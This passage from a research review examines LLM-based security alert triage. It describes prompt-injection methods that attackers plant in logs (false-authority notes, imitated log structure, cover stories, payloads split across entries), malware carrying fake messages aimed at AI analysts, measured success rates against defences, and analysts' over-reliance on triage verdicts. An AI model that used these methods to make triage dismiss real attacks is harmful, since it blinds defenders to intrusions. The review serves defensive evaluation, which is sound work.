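| Qwen3-4B, labelled data, two passes | 10.2 | 0 |

Replacing Gemini 4 with the one-pass Qwen model would look like an improvement, even though the Qwen model missed 15 attacks and Gemini 4 missed none. False alarms would fall from 5.8 to 2.2 a day, each answer would cost less on a busy system, and the logs would stay in-house. Two of the three Qwen models did much better than the one-pass model, so a familiar model name doesn't guarantee similar verdicts.

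These comparisons show how much replacing a model can matter, but they don't measure the effect of a supplier's ordinary update, in which the new version may be close to the old one. The change may also come from something other than the model. Canale warns that results depend on the prompt and the provider as well as the version, and the refusals at Hugging Face showed that a provider's safety filter can stop a model from reading an attack at all.

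A setting that worked for one model can also fail for the next. Suppose a team lets a model close alerts only when its stated confidence is at least 0.9. If the replacement model outputs 0.9 every time, as the trained Qwen models did, the threshold no longer blocks anything. A chart of stated confidence would show the change at once, because every value would be the same.

A verdict can change without an update, because Gemini 4 can answer the same alert differently even at the setting meant to remove randomness. When Canale compared alerts with and without added text, about 10% of verdicts flipped for reasons unrelated to the text. To distinguish an update's effect from this noise, a team would have to run the old and new versions several times each on the same alerts, including real attacks.

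A SOC also has to know which model version produced each verdict. Tsegai and colleagues used the version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025, so anyone repeating their test can request that version while OpenAI still offers it. A SOC that calls a model by a general name may get a new version without changing anything. If it stores the exact version with every verdict, it can at least match a sudden shift in closures to the day of an update, then replay saved alerts to check whether the affected ones included attacks.

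## Whether attackers can steer triage through the data it reads

Attackers can deliberately cause missed detections by writing text into the logs that a triage model reads. This has worked in researchers' tests, with success rates from 0% to 96% depending on the text, the model and the task. Blunt commands mostly fail now, but false claims that sound like ordinary work succeed more often. Security companies have also found malware containing text written for AI analysts, though none of their reports shows that the text fooled a victim's triage.

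### Four kinds of injected text

Pandey and Bhujang ran the most detailed test of alert data. They used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and four kinds of text:

- A direct command tells the model to drop its instructions and call the event harmless.
- A false claim of authority poses as a note from someone in the security team who has already cleared the event.
- An imitation of trusted structure copies the formatting that normally ends a log or introduces a verdict, so the attacker's words seem to come from the system.
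- A disguised command is made to look like encoded data, which might get it past a simple filter.

Each test used 200 generated log entries. Of these, 120 recorded attacks such as password guessing or database injection, and each attack entry included the attacker's text in one field that an outsider can write to. The imagined attacker had no account and didn't know the model's instructions. The model either labelled each entry, summarised it or recommended a response. Four kinds of text, three jobs and four levels of defence make 48 combinations.

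An injection succeeded if the model labelled an attack benign, recommended doing nothing about it, or wrote a summary that omitted the attack, played it down or followed the attacker's instruction. Direct commands never got an attack labelled benign, and they worked on at most 15% of summaries and 9% of recommendations. Disguised commands never worked. These zeros also show that the model could recognise the attacks when the added text had no effect on it.

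Direct commands used to work much better. Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simulated analyst based on earlier research. Their simulation predicted that direct commands would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended model. The real figure was 0%, probably because model makers have trained against the best-known phrases. A team that tests its triage tool only with those phrases could easily conclude that the tool is safe.

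The other two kinds of text did work. This table gives their success rates against each defence.

| Job and text | No defence | Fields marked as data | Marked, plus phrase filter | Marked, plus fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label: imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary: false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary: imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
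| Recommendation: false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation: imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt, possibly because the model has to select which facts to include and can leave out the important one without stating anything false. In one example, an entry plainly showed a database attack, but the model summarized it as "routine application traffic".

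By the paper's scoring, none of the summaries corrupted by imitated structure contained an explicit benign label, so a monitor that searched for such labels would have missed them all. The scoring may partly explain that result, since the example summary does use the word "benign", but the warning about such monitors still makes sense.

### What the defences achieved

To mark fields as data, code wraps each field in labelled tags, and the instructions tell the model not to obey anything inside them. The phrase filter keeps this marking and also replaces suspicious wording before the model reads it. The last defence uses marking without the filter and limits the output to a few prepared labels or sentences. It did best on average, cutting attack success from 26.6% to 11.8%.

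That average makes the defended system look safer than it is, because it gives half its weight to direct and disguised commands, which hardly ever worked anyway. For false authority and imitated structure alone, the average fell from about 51% to 24%. An attacker who knew which text worked best for each task would still have corrupted 33% of labels, 38% of summaries and 20% of recommendations.

Labelling is the job closest to closing an alert, and the simplest defence worked best there. Marking fields as data cut the success rate of false-authority attacks from 68% to 15%. Also restricting the model to fixed answers raised the rate to 33%, and with 120 attacks per test that rise is too large to be chance. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a model with fewer possible answers defers more to the forged authority, but they didn't test this. Either way, limiting the output can't help the model judge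 the evidence, because it has already read the claim by the time it answers.

Each test included 80 harmless entries to expose a defence that calls everything malicious, but Pandey and Bhujang don't report how the model labelled them, so readers can't tell how often the defences cause false alarms. They also didn't test the phrase filter together with fixed answers, a combination that might have worked better than either alone.

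The attacks in this test are the kind that strangers try on any public server, and most such attempts fail, so hiding one matters less than hiding an intruder who has already got in. But the study shows that a stranger can include text meant to steer triage in the same request as the attack, with no extra effort.

### Why another benchmark found higher rates

Two months later, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, reported much higher attack success rates. Their benchmark, LogInject, has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain hostile text. Across three commercial models, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and up to 88.2%. Layered defences cut the success rate to 8.4%.

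The 83.4% and Pandey and Bhujang's 26.6% are averages over different things, so they don't contradict each other. Pandey and Bhujang deliberately included kinds of text that turned out not to work. Their most successful pairings reached 68% and 96%, one below LogInject's peak and one above it.

The attacks in LogInject also had different goals: hiding activity, creating false alarms, extracting information and taking over the output. Only hiding activity is clearly a silent failure, so the 83.4% doesn't measure the share of attacks that a triage model would dismiss.

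The choice of model probably matters at least as much. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models the same 32 hostile texts in cloud logs, five times each, and counted how often they ran the attacker's command word for word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, while Llama 3.3 70B did in 86.2% of runs. The models were debugging agents with permission to run commands, so the rates don't carry over to triage. But if models can differ that much on identical text, three commercial models could easily differ from gpt-4o-mini.

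Shah's results also depended on the agents' instructions: when the agents were instructed not to carry out fixes, the rate of running the command dropped to 0% for most models, but Llama still ran it 30% of the time. That instruction has no direct equivalent in triage, because a triage model has to reach a verdict whether or not it is allowed to carry out fixes.

With defences in place, the two log studies report closer figures, 8.4% and 11.8%. Both come from fixed collections of attacks, but a real attacker can change the text after seeing a defence work. For example, Karanjai and colleagues split hostile text across several log entries so that a filter checking each entry separately found nothing, and this succeeded 76.4% of the time. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which collected attacks on an email assistant through a public challenge, notes that researchers have done little systematic testing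 of defences against attackers who adapt.

### How much else the model reads

An attacker's text has no effect unless the model reads it, and many tools keep logs in a searchable database and give the model only the entries that match an analyst's question. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* covers 2,250 runs of such a tool with five small open models. The hostile text was in a user-agent field, and an attack counted as successful if the summary gave the attacker's email address as a contact.

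Overall this happened in 16.1% of runs, but the rate varied greatly with the number of logs. With ten logs and one hostile entry, it happened in 60.4% of runs. With 50 logs, the model received the hostile entry every time and never repeated the address. With 100 logs, the search didn't return the entry at all, so those runs didn't test whether the model would resist it. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, likewise note that ordinary searches rarely return injected text unless the attacker has designed it to be found.

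Triage offers much less of this protection, because the tool fetches the events behind each alert, and those events contain the attacker's text. Canale's pipeline limits each alert to 25 events, which is between the 10 logs at which the attack often worked and the 50 at which it failed. Emerging Evaluations Project warns teams not to rely on a high volume of logs, because narrow investigations and quiet periods produce small batches.

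With ten logs, repeating the hostile entry cut the attack's success rate from 60.4% to 13.6%, perhaps because the models treated the repetition as noise. These tests also provide little evidence about whether hostile text can hide an attack from the analyst, because a summary that sends the analyst to the wrong email address can still report the intrusion. The summaries in the published examples do report it, and they call it critical.

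### Cover stories and an attacker who retries

Canale tested both commands and lies on his simulated company's alerts. He first added fixed texts, such as commands to close the alert, a fake tool call and a request to switch off alerting. He ran each case with and without the text to separate its effect from the model's ordinary mistakes.

When he put these texts in half of the fields that outsiders or staff can write to, neither Google model closed a case because of them. He then filled every writable field in the attack's own events with them. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed one case because of the text but escalated three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none because of it and changed its verdict on some to "malicious". The counts are small enough to be due to chance, but a blunt command may well reveal an attack, since ordinary software has little reason to contain instructions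 to an AI.

He then had another language model write the text, using only the fields that an attacker controls. After each try, the model received only the verdict and could write a new version.

The successful texts were cover stories. One claimed that a team had approved a debugging tool for an urgent fix. Another made a command line look like a routine health check, and a third added a ticket number to a justification. The counts below are calculated from Canale's percentages.

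| | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases tested | 46 | 28 |
| Closed without any added text | 19 (41%) | 4 (14%) |
| Others closed on the first try | 6 of 27 (22%) | 4 of 24 (17%) |
| Others closed by the last try | 15 of 27 (56%), eight tries | 4 of 24 (17%), four tries |
| Closed in total | 34 of 46 (74%) | 8 of 28 (29%) |

Cover stories doubled the number of cases that Gemini 4 closed and nearly doubled the number for flash-lite. A policy gate, a set of fixed rules for what the model may close, roughly halved the attacker's success against both. Even so, flash-lite closed more cases without any trick than the attacker added in eight tries, so for a weak model, ordinary misjudgement is at least as big a problem as manipulation.

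The comparison between the models is less certain than it looks. Flash-lite faced up to eight tries and Gemini 4 faced four, although Gemini 4 closed no more cases after the first try. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 37% to 72% for flash-lite and 7% to 36% for Gemini 4. The attacking model was small and had a limited budget, so a model that writes better attacks might do more damage.

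Part of the 56% could also be luck. In the fixed-text test, about 10% of verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the text. Suppose every new version had an independent 10% chance of turning a verdict to benign. The chance of at least one benign verdict in eight tries would then be

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%,

which is almost exactly what the attacker achieved. The assumption is too generous to luck, because some of those changes went the other way and repeated tries on one case are unlikely to be independent. Flash-lite's 22% on the first try is also above 10%, though 27 cases are too few to be sure. Giving the model eight meaningless rewordings of each alert would show how much of the 56% is persuasion.

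Some evidence suggests that the cover stories themselves matter. Canale replayed the attacker's 227 texts against a small model, Qwen3-4B, that he had trained on labelled alerts. It closed 28% of the attacks in their original form and 28% with fixed commands added, but 36% to 40% with cover stories. If any change to the text were enough, the commands should have raised the rate too. A version also trained with reinforcement learning gave a weaker result, closing 15% of the original attacks and 13% to 21% of those with cover stories.

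The cover stories also resemble the false claims of authority that worked on gpt-4o-mini. Results from two quite different set-ups therefore suggest that claims of approval work better than commands.

### Why marking text as data doesn't stop lies

Canale's instructions already told the triage model to treat every field as untrusted data. A cover story, like the false backup note, doesn't break that rule because it deceives the model without containing an instruction.

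Removing the field wouldn't be a good solution either. Companies ask for a justification on emergency access requests to help distinguish an engineer fixing an outage from someone stealing data. Engineers often write, truthfully, that a colleague approved an urgent fix. If the model ignored every such statement, many of the false alarms it was supposed to remove would come back.

Checking the claim against the company's own records can help, as with the backup schedule. If a command line mentions an approved change, a tool could look up the ticket and check that it exists, was open at the time, and covers this machine and account. These checks would catch a made-up ticket number or a real one copied from an unrelated ticket. An intruder using a stolen staff account could open a genuine ticket, so the tool should also check who approved it.

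These lookups only work if the company keeps accurate records. Engineers sometimes fix a problem before writing the ticket, and a strict check would send every alert from those fixes to an analyst. That is probably acceptable for emergency access, which should be rare, but less so for command lines that run thousands of times a day.

Pandey and Bhujang propose a related safeguard. The system would record where each field came from, and the model would have to cite the fields that support a benign verdict. Ordinary code could then refuse to close an alert if an attacker can write all the cited fields. They didn't test this, and a model might cite a field the attacker can't write while still relying on the cover story. Canale's models cited whole events, which isn't precise enough for this check, because one event can combine a trustworthy timestamp with a command line that the attacker typed.

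AIDA, the triage system from Tsegai and colleagues, could have the same weakness, because a cover story provides the kind of positive evidence that lets it close an alert. Its rule is safer if it counts only evidence that the attacker could not have planted or altered.

Code can copy facts such as the machine name, address and account straight from the log into the report, leaving the model to write only the interpretation. An attacker might still influence the interpretation, but the analyst would at least start with the right machine.

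### Whether attackers can see the verdicts

The retrying attacker in Canale's test learned the verdict after every try, which most outsiders can't do. Someone probing a public website can at most watch for a reaction. If the SOC blocks an address or locks an account, someone or something has probably escalated the alert. If nothing happens, the attacker learns less, because the model may have closed the alert or the alert may still be waiting for an analyst.

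Retrying on a live target is also risky for the attacker. Against flash-lite, 21 of the 27 cases that needed a cover story stayed open after the first try, as did 20 of 24 against Gemini 4. If analysts read those alerts promptly, they would see the attack and a false statement they could check, and they would often catch the attacker before the eighth try.

An attacker with more resources could test cover stories privately, without leaving a trace in the target's logs. Commercial models are open to any customer, so the attacker could use the same model as the target SOC if they knew or guessed which one it was. Testing on the triage product itself would be better still, if they could get access to it. A story that worked in testing might still fail in the SOC, because its instructions, context and detection rules may differ.

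Canale's replay gives a rough idea of how well such practice transfers. His reinforcement-trained Qwen model closed 5 of 34 cases in their original form, and 11 if the attacker could pick the best of the texts written against the Google models. Picking the best requires knowing which texts work, so 11 is an upper limit for texts prepared this way, and an attacker with one chance would do worse.

Some attackers can read the verdicts directly, such as an insider on the security team or an intruder who has broken into the ticketing system or an analyst's mailbox. A SOC should therefore restrict access to triage verdicts as carefully as access to detection rules, even though a list of closed alerts may not seem sensitive.

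For most outsiders, the first-try figures of 22% and 17% are therefore a better guide than 56%. But a practised attacker could succeed more often than those figures suggest, because they would start with a better story than Canale's small model wrote on its first attempt.

### Injected text in a real Windows log

All of this depends on the attacker's text reaching the model, and logging software may shorten, reformat or drop the fields that carry it. Pandey and Bhujang used synthetic logs and acknowledge that real ones could make injection either easier or harder. *Poisoning the SOC*, Seymour's poster at the DEF CON 34 security conference, traces which attacker-written fields survive in a working SIEM and reach the AI agents behind it.

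A consultant at the security company LevelBlue tested two such fields in Windows, the username and domain it records for a failed login attempt. The documentation he found gave a 20-character limit for the username, but when he sent 120 characters in each field, Windows recorded all 240.

He then used the two fields for an instruction unrelated to closing the alert, telling the model to replace the machine name and address in its summary with false ones and not to mention the change. When he asked a language model to summarize the log entry, it gave the wrong machine and address and recommended investigating that address. An analyst who followed the summary would have started in the wrong place while the real attack continued elsewhere.

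LevelBlue's test shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it succeeds. It consists of one exchange with an unnamed model and two sentences of instructions. The Microsoft product involved was Windows, which produced the log, so the test doesn't show that a Microsoft AI tool would make the same mistake.

The consultant told Microsoft about the long username and domain fields before publishing. Microsoft replied that the issue didn't meet its threshold for immediate servicing. That is defensible, since shortening the username field would still leave attackers web addresses, user agents and command lines, which have to be long. But it means SOCs can't expect the makers of logging software to solve the problem.

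Length limits help a little. The 400-character limit in Canale's pipeline would cut off a long text but not a 240-character instruction, and most cover stories are even shorter.

### Malware with text for AI analysts

Criminals and state-backed groups have begun to put such text in malware. These cases mostly concern tools that examine suspicious files rather than triage alerts, but a SOC may use the results of file analysis in triage. If an AI wrongly calls a file harmless, an analyst or a triage model could then close the alert about it.

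In 2025 Check Point Research found a program with a message to an AI analyst in its code. According to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), the message was meant to get the file wrongly judged benign. The rest of the program looked unfinished. It prepared resources it never used and printed to the screen the data it had supposedly stolen, instead of sending it anywhere. The researchers were tempted to call it a proof of concept. The program shows that someone had thought of the method, but it's weak evidence that anyone was using it against victims.

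Gaslight, a 2026 backdoor for Macs, is more serious. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* links it with high confidence to a group of attackers aligned with North Korea. The backdoor receives commands through the messaging service Telegram. Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* reports that it can steal browser data and copy the file that holds a user's encrypted passwords.

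The program contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes in all. They imitate the internal messages of an AI analysis tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *macOS Backdoor Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Triage*. They describe failures that never happened, so that the AI will give up or refuse to continue. The attacks in Pandey and Bhujang's tests also imitated trusted structure, but with a different aim.

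Attackers may find it easier to make the AI stop before finishing its analysis than to make it call malware harmless, because the model doesn't have to reach a false conclusion. As with the refusals at Hugging Face, the failure would be silent if the software didn't send the unfinished analysis to a person.

SentinelLABS documents what the text was built to do but doesn't show that it worked. Paganini (2026), in *macOS.Gaslight*, writes that someone uploaded a sample to the malware-scanning site VirusTotal on 22 May and that conventional scanners still didn't detect it when the report came out. That isn't evidence that the fake messages worked, because those scanners don't use a language model. By the time Moonlock wrote its report, 29 security vendors detected a sample.

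*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* makes the same distinction for attacks on SOCs. It lists the false malware verdict as an observed aim, but suppressed alerts, skipped escalations and rewritten findings only as possible extensions. The absence of a proven case is only somewhat reassuring, because a successful attack could go unnoticed.

Attackers adapted to automated detectors before language models, and their success depended heavily on what they knew about the detector. Canale took 1,000 malware files that MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, had correctly detected. Adding random bytes to the end of a file never evaded detection, and adding bytes from harmless programs worked at most 1% of the time. When the attack used the network's internal calculations to choose 10 kilobytes of padding, 16.8% of the files evaded detection. Against Gemini 4, an attacker with no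 knowledge of the model's internals got 17% of the remaining cases closed on its first try, using a sentence or so of ordinary text.

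## Whether analysts catch the tool's mistakes

Analysts correct AI triage tools fairly often, but mostly when the tool raises a false alarm. They seem much less likely to correct it when it labels a real threat benign, which is the mistake that causes a silent failure.

### What analysts kept and what they changed

At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues compared the assistant's drafts with the reports analysts filed on 108 tickets between late April and July 2026. Six analysts handled these tickets, and three of them together handled 100. Using the assistant was voluntary, and managers offered it only to experienced analysts.

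The analysts reused some or all of the draft's text in 98 tickets (91%) but kept its verdict in only 72 (67%). The published totals imply this breakdown:

| Assistant's draft verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts lowered the verdict in 34 tickets, raised it in two, and never overturned a benign draft. They also deleted a recommended action in 34 tickets, mostly the same ones, and never added or strengthened an action. In 26 tickets, many of them about the students' tunnels, they deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty and closed the alert as benign.

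Banstola and colleagues think these results ease the worry that analysts will trust AI too much. Analysts showed signs of checking the assistant's work. They added their own screenshots to 51 tickets and filled in missing evidence by hand in 12. One analyst asked where a suspicious domain name had come from and discovered that the assistant had invented it.

But nearly all the changed verdicts moved towards closing the alert, so they don't show whether analysts would notice a wrong "benign". The 38 benign drafts may not have included any wrong ones. If real attacks were as rare as at the Illinois supercomputing centre, the chance of even one among those drafts would be about 0.4%.

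The study also can't establish whether the closures were right. Nobody investigated the tickets independently, and the analysts had read the draft before they decided, so their agreement with it doesn't confirm that it was correct. They also chose which tickets to give the assistant. They may have been more careful than they would be with a management-approved tool, because this one was unofficial and they used it at their own risk.

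### Why screenshots raised reuse

In the first four weeks, analysts used the assistant on only 1.4% of the SOC's tickets. It reported its lookup results as text, and one analyst insisted on repeating every query by hand even though the text was correct. The researchers then had the software take a screenshot of the page behind each lookup. In the last four weeks, analysts used the assistant on 47.9% of tickets.

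The screenshot of the reputation service's page showed analysts at a glance that the lookup had happened and what it had returned. Although the model could invent a sentence about an address's reputation, it produced only text and couldn't have faked the image. Analysts already attached such screenshots to their own reports.

A screenshot confirms a fact, but the analyst still has to decide whether that fact makes the alert harmless. The screenshot also can't show that the assistant skipped a lookup it should have made.

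The amount of text that analysts reuse from a draft is also a poor guide to its accuracy. The median overlap between draft and final report was 69.8% under the assistant's original instructions and 94.2% under revised instructions that changed only the report's layout. Different tickets and analysts may explain part of that rise, but a better layout can make a draft more acceptable without making its verdict more reliable.

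### A trial with planted errors

Testing whether analysts catch a wrong "benign" verdict requires showing them cases where the verdict is known to be wrong. Bono (2025) did this for Microsoft with 167 security analysts in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. The analysts judged emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious, and some saw verdicts from Microsoft's triage agent.

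The agent had judged all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono had to create its mistakes. He changed the agent's verdict on some malicious emails to "not malicious" and attached an explanation taken from a similar harmless email. He created false alarms the same way. Each analyst received 25 emails, including one planted miss and one planted false alarm.

The table compares the 56 analysts who saw the agent's verdicts with 52 who worked without AI.

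| Agent's verdict on the email | Called malicious without AI | Called malicious with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 82% | 88% |
| Malicious, planted false alarm | 48% | 54% |
| Not malicious, correct | 35% | 14% |
| Not malicious, planted miss | 83% | 54% |

When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack (about 26 of 56), compared with 17% of those without AI (about 9 of 52). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 12 to 46 percentage points. The agent's "malicious" verdicts had no statistically significant effect, so Bono is right that analysts didn't rubber-stamp them. But silent failures come from the verdicts that clear an email.

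The benign verdicts also prevented many false alarms. A standard measure from signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish two things from how readily they raise an alarm:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

The measure d′ = z(H) − z(F) shows how well people tell malicious emails from harmless ones. H is the share of malicious emails that people call malicious, F is the share of harmless emails that they call malicious, and z converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Without AI, d′ was about 1.34 (H = 83%, F = 35%). When the agent showed a benign verdict, d′ was about 1.18 (H = 54%, F = 14%). These are rough figures from group averages, but they suggest that analysts could still tell the emails apart almost as well and mainly wanted stronger evidence before contradicting the agent.

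Some of that caution was reasonable. Bono told the analysts that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct. He also gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so calling an email malicious paid off only if its probability p of being malicious satisfied

4p > 1 − p, or p > 20%.

After a benign verdict, the email's contents had to raise that probability from 5% to above 20%. The selective tool in the 10,000-alert example was wrong in only about one closure in 3,300. A sensible reviewer would need much stronger evidence to disagree with it, so even a conscientious one would probably miss some of its errors.

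The trial has several limits besides Microsoft testing its own product. It used phishing emails instead of SIEM alerts, and it lasted about an hour, which is too short to show whether people check less after months with a reliable tool. The analysts with AI also saw the flagged emails first, and the planted miss was among the last 20. A third group saw the emails in the same order without verdicts, which could have separated the effect of order from the effect of the AI, but Bono doesn't report how often that group missed the planted email.

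The planted misses may also have been too easy to catch. Bono made them from emails that the agent had recognised as malicious. An email that fools the agent may look more convincing to people too.

The trial also partly fills a gap in the evidence by testing people and an AI on the same items with known answers. Analysts without AI found 79% of the malicious emails, and the agent found all of them. But there were only 11 malicious emails, and the agent's recall was near 80% in Microsoft's larger internal samples. An agent with that recall would have about a 9% chance of finding all 11.

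### Whether to review benign verdicts at all

Bono concludes that analysts shouldn't review emails the agent judges benign, because they tend to agree with the agent anyway. Microsoft's product already closes those emails automatically. With a flawless agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as they did without AI. With an agent that had 80% recall and precision, and a queue in which a fifth of the emails were malicious, they found 3.1 times as many. Most of the gain came from not reading the emails the agent had cleared.

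But analysts who did read them still caught 54% of the planted misses. Let r be the share of malicious emails that the agent flags. At the trial's rates, analysts who read only the flagged emails find 0.88r of the malicious ones. Those who read everything find

0.88r + 0.54(1 − r).

| Agent's recall (r) | Found if analysts read only flagged emails | Found if analysts read everything |
|---|---|---|
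| 80% | 70% | 81% |
| 90% | 79% | 85% |
| 95% | 84% | 86% |

With an agent at 80%, reviewing the benign verdicts would recover about 11 points of recall but use up nearly all the time saved. Analysts with AI took about 50 minutes to read all 25 emails and those without took 57, a difference that could be due to chance. (The results table gives these times in seconds per email, but they only make sense as minutes for the whole queue.) With an agent at 95%, the review would add less than three points of recall.

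Review is even harder to justify where attacks are rarer than in a phishing queue, because analysts would read far more harmless alerts for each missed attack they found. A SOC could decide that this isn't worth the time, but it should then rely on the model's recall alone and not expect analysts to catch what the model misses.

### How analysts use and check AI at work

Analysts sometimes rely on AI without asking it for a verdict. Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at one SOC put to GPT-4 over ten months. According to Ndichu and colleagues, 31% of the questions, the largest category, were about understanding, analysing and writing commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text. The analysts mostly made the decisions themselves. But if the model describes a malicious command as routine maintenance, an analyst may close the alert, and the ticket may not show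 that AI was involved.

Summaries can mislead in the same way. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Kramer and colleagues, which involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details or introduced errors. Summaries that people wrote with AI took less effort and were more readable and consistent. An analyst who knows the incident can restore a missing detail, but one who has only the summary may not notice the omission.

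For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers and managers. In almost every interview, participants rated over-reliance on the AI highest of the five risks they were given, mainly because it could let real attacks through. A few admitted that they didn't always check the AI's output.

One SOC manager described how people find that the tool works, skip one review because it is easier, and then skip more, until the model makes most of the decisions "and we are not even noticing it". Participants also blamed time pressure, tiredness, inexperience, and feeling less responsible for a decision shared with a machine.

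These are perceptions, and the researchers themselves had put over-reliance on the list. Participants may also have exaggerated how carefully they check. The interviews therefore help explain why people might stop checking, but they can't show how often this happens.

Some participants said that only experts can reliably spot the AI's mistakes, while others thought that juniors benefit most from it. If both are right, the analysts it helps most will be the least able to catch its mistakes. The university SOC avoided this problem during its study by giving the assistant only to experienced staff.

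### Confidence displays

A tool could help analysts decide which verdicts to check by showing its confidence in each one. Chowdhury and Tanvir argue that a poorly designed confidence display makes analysts miss more attacks, and that one tied to the harm each mistake would cause makes them miss fewer. They tested this on recorded network traffic with two conventional classifiers, but used fixed rules in place of human analysts.

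The simulated analyst escalates an alert at a score of 0.5 or more when shown a plain label, and at 0.7 or more when shown raw confidence. With the proposed display, it escalates when the calibrated probability reaches about 0.091, the threshold set by a ten-to-one cost ratio.

| Simulated display | Misses, logistic regression | False alarms, logistic regression | Misses, random forest | False alarms, random forest |
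|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Raw confidence | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated, with cost threshold | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

Raising a cut-off on the same scores cannot reduce misses, so the harm from raw confidence follows from the assumption that people would wait for a confidence of 0.7. The harm was small with the random forest, where misses rose by only 109. The improvement in the last row comes largely from a much lower cut-off, which also produced about 50% more false alarms than the plain label.

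The proposed display also has a safety rule that escalates alerts with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, because the model's predictions in that range are uncertain. The rule had no effect in this test because the display already escalated every alert with a probability above 0.091.

The results support a low threshold but can't show how people would react to the display. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a 40-participant study to find out but haven't yet run it.

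Analysts in Bono's trial knew the agent's approximate error rate and still missed almost half of the planted attacks. At the university, analysts deleted the assistant's statements of uncertainty from about a quarter of the reports they filed. They may have had good reasons, but anyone reading those closed tickets later can't tell which verdicts the assistant had marked as uncertain. Keeping the original draft with the final report would preserve that information with almost no effort.

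### A second AI as reviewer

Some of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed suggested that a second model could do the checking if people tire of it. But a reviewing model may also accept another tool's output. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found this when it tested eleven model configurations on software code.

Liu and Gao had each model judge whether a piece of C or C++ code contained a security flaw. They gave it notes like those from an automated code scanner, some of them deliberately false. A false assurance was a note that the code made a safety check when it didn't, and a false alarm was a note that a check was missing when it was there. They compared each kind with true notes about the same operations in the same code.

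The model deepseek-chat recognised 75% of the flawed pieces of code when given true notes, but only 64% when given false assurances. False alarms instead raised the share of repaired code that it correctly classified as safe from 67% to 79%, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

Accuracy can hide this effect in a model that calls nearly everything flawed, since a false alarm can't push it much further. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

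assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(flawed | false alarm) − P(flawed | true notes).

They then wrote down a prediction and repeated the test on seven new models. The average assurance shift was +0.11 and the average alarm shift was −0.06, so false assurances tended to persuade the models, while false alarms had a slight opposite effect to the one intended. Four of the seven models found significantly fewer flaws when given false assurances, by 13 to 19 percentage points. Neither kind of false message had much effect on one model, Kimi K2.6.

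The models missed false assurances mostly because they did not check them. In its ordinary answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate request to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances.

The analysts in Bono's trial were likewise most easily misled by reassurance. A second AI that reads "benign, scheduled backup" gets the same kind of reassurance, so it may simply agree. It is uncertain how strongly the code test's result applies to alerts, because the models in that test could refute a false note by reading the code they were given, but a model reviewing an alert may have to search for missing logs.

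Telling the model to be sceptical didn't reliably solve the problem. When Liu and Gao presented the assurances as claims to verify, deepseek-chat's detection of flaws rose from 64% to 82%. On new code, the same change raised it only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A separate checking step worked better. The first request compared each claim with the code, and the second gave the model the confirmed notes and a list of the claims the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate when it was given false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The method doubles the number of requests.

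For triage, this suggests asking the second model specific questions it can answer from the records, such as whether the backup schedule lists this job on this server. If asked whether it agrees with the closure, the second model may simply accept the first model's account.

### Remedies and what they cost

Analysts could judge an alert themselves before they see the AI's verdict. Liu and Gao cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which deciding first made people rely less on wrong advice. It would also keep analysts in practice, which Bainbridge thought essential.

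However, an analyst who judges first has to do the investigation that the tool was meant to save. Judging first can also create many disagreements between analyst and agent. In Bono's trial, analysts without AI called 35% of harmless emails malicious, so a SOC that escalated every disagreement would have a large new queue. A SOC could probably have analysts judge first only for a small share of alerts, such as those about its most important servers.

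Research summarised by Liu and Gao found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. A benign verdict should therefore come with a specific fact that analysts can check quickly, such as the schedule entry for the backup. In one explanation from Bono's trial, the agent wrote that its analysis had "found no evidence of phishing", which gives an analyst little to check.

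Someone has to connect the tool to the records that contain such facts. The practitioners that Thurner and colleagues interviewed considered this one of the main difficulties, because their customers' security products often don't work together.

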